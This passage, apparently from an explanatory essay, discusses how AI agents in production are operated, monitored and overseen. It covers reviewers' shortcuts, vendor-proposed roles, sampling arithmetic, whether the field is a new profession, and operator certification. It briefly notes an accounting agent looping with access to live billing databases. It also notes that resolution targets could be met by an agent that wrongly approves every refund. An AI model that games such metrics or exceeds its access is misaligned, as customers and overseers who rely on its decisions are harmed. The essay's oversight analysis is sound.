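| trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | accept its reading of consumer law | the reviewer can't recognise a mistake |

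One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when the agents agreed. As with shadow mode, agreement is weak evidence that the agents are right when the same thing, such as an ambiguous prompt, has misled both.

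The developers found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needs, because things that can go unsaid with a colleague may have to be spelled out for a model. They also struggled to understand code they hadn't written, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Whenever the agent corrected a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. For a 500-line change with three rounds of corrections, that means reading 2,000 lines.

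Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. But the study didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, so employers can't use it to judge which ones are safe. Its participants were also experienced programmers at well-funded companies, and their work can be tested automatically. Staff who check refunds mostly have no such tests, though they can read a refund in full in a couple of minutes.

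### The jobs that vendors describe

Software vendors have begun to propose job titles for this work. Salesforce's *Your Agent is Live. Now What?* recommends an "Agent Operations Engineer", who would monitor the live agent and respond to incidents, much as a site reliability engineer does. Other staff would be responsible for the agent's business goals, keep its data up to date, design it and read its transcripts. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, describes an "AI observability engineer" in Sekuj (2026), *What Is an AI Observability Engineer?*. This person collects traces, sets up alerts, investigates failures and reports on reliability, and needs to know SQL, Python and evaluation design.

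Both companies sell software for the people they describe, so they benefit if customers create these jobs. Sekuj says the role is appearing on job boards but doesn't say how often. Better evidence would be a count of advertisements for the role over time, with the duties they list, compared with advertisements for reliability engineers. If most advertisements for the new role ask for the same skills plus experience with language models, the job is mostly reliability engineering under a new title.

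Operators also need some statistics to judge the vendors' advice. Salesforce suggests that people read 5% to 10% of conversations. For the refund shop's 10,000 daily requests, that is 500 to 1,000 conversations, or 17 to 33 hours of reading a day at two minutes each. A shop with 100 requests a day would read only five to ten, and would take 100 to 200 days to collect 1,000 cases. The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on the number of cases people read, not the share, so the large shop could read a smaller share and the small one should read a larger share.

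Salesforce also proposes that agents should aim to resolve more than 70% of cases without staff and escalate fewer than 15%. An agent that approved every refund request would easily meet both targets, even if many of those decisions were wrong. The reliability figures that Sekuj wants engineers to report, such as uptime and the time taken to detect and resolve incidents, don't include the share of wrong decisions either.

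*Managing AI Agents in Production* (Kong, 2025) divides people's work into monitoring agents and improving them. It suggests that compliance agents need a lot of human involvement and workflow automation agents only a little. The type of work is a poor guide on its own to how much involvement an agent needs. The accounting agent that got stuck in a loop probably counted as workflow automation, but its access to the live billing databases should have mattered more than its category.

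### A new profession or an extension of an old one?

People who consider running agents a new profession emphasise that an agent chooses its own steps. LeadDev's *The architecture gap your AI agent will expose* (2026) argues that agent operations is a separate discipline from MLOps, the established practice of deploying and monitoring machine learning models. A conventional model takes an input and returns a prediction, while an agent may make three tool calls for one question and 30 for a similar-looking one, which makes its cost and capacity hard to plan. LinearB's *Guardian agents keep AI workforces aligned in production* goes further. It says the usual cycle of building, testing, releasing and monitoring doesn't work for agents, and recommends supervising them as managers supervise employees.

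That last claim is too strong. The refund shop can still test a new version and release it gradually, although it needs repeated runs and larger samples. Spending caps, narrow permissions and off-switches also work much as before. Even LeadDev cites the engineer Kelsey Hightower's view that the fundamentals of reliable systems have not changed.

Most descriptions of the field place it in this older tradition. IBM's *What is AgentOps?* calls agent operations a "roughly-defined" set of practices that builds on earlier operations fields. *Agent System Operations* (2026), an academic survey, treats agents as the latest in a line of systems that runs from ordinary IT infrastructure through cloud software to machine learning. Artefact's *The Future of Agentic Supervision* (2025), based partly on interviews at 14 companies, found that supervising agents extends existing practice but needs much more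 governance. Artefact is a consultancy, so it has a commercial interest in that need.

Subject knowledge is the hardest part to add. A short course could teach a reliability engineer the arithmetic of false flags and sample sizes, but it wouldn't qualify them to decide whether a patient should stay on a heart medicine. In Utah, physicians make that decision. The refund shop needs someone who knows the returns policy and the usual ways people try to cheat it. Agent operators would still depend on these experts, who already have their own professions or jobs.

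Most companies would therefore do better to combine existing roles than to look for one person who can do everything. An engineer would manage the limits and the off-switch, a subject expert would judge sampled decisions, and someone with statistical training would work out how many to sample. In a small company, one person may have to do all of this. Whatever titles these people hold, the company has to decide who may switch the agent off at night without asking anyone. Knight Capital had never settled this for its order router.

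### Should operators need a certificate now?

Employers with no experience of agents can't easily tell whether an operator is competent or just confident, and a recognised exam would help. It could also help deployers of high-risk systems in the EU show that the people overseeing those systems are competent, as the AI Act will require from December 2027. There seems to be demand for training. In a Kyndryl survey cited by TechRadar, only 29% of business leaders said their staff could use AI effectively, although using AI is a different skill from running an agent that acts on live systems.

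The case for waiting is that the material changes quickly. Microsoft retired its exam for AI engineers on 30 June 2026 and replaced it with one centred on agents. AWS had dropped its machine learning speciality exam three months earlier. NVIDIA's certificate is valid for two years, long enough for a supplier to release several successors to the model an operator learned on. OpenAI has told developers to revise the instructions they wrote for models older than GPT-6 Astra.

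Experts also disagree on the right answers, so an examiner who marks an answer wrong may be enforcing an opinion. Suppose exam candidates were asked whether an agent may pay a refund without a person's approval. LeadDev would keep agents from writing directly to systems that update financial records, so the answer would be no, even for £8. AWS would involve a person when the stakes, the agent's confidence or its abilities cross a set threshold, so the answer would depend on the case.

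Much of what an operator needs to know is older than language models and will still apply when the models change. The formula for correcting a grader's errors dates from 1978. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed why a limit must block an order instead of just reporting it. An exam could cover sampling, permissions, incident response and safe shutdown. Particular models and products could be left to short courses that suppliers update as often as they like.

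An exam for people who run AI agents should be practical. The candidate could receive 1,000 traces from a simulated refund agent, a grader that raises false flags, and a dashboard that looks normal. The examiners would know the right answers because they had planted the errors. The candidate would have to estimate the error rate, find out that most of the new errors concern gift cards, and decide whether to switch off the refund tool or only send gift-card cases to staff. This would cost more to run than a $200 multiple-choice test, but a company could start by giving the exercise to its own staff. If people with one of today's certificates did no better than colleagues without it, the company would have a good reason not to ask for that certificate when hiring.
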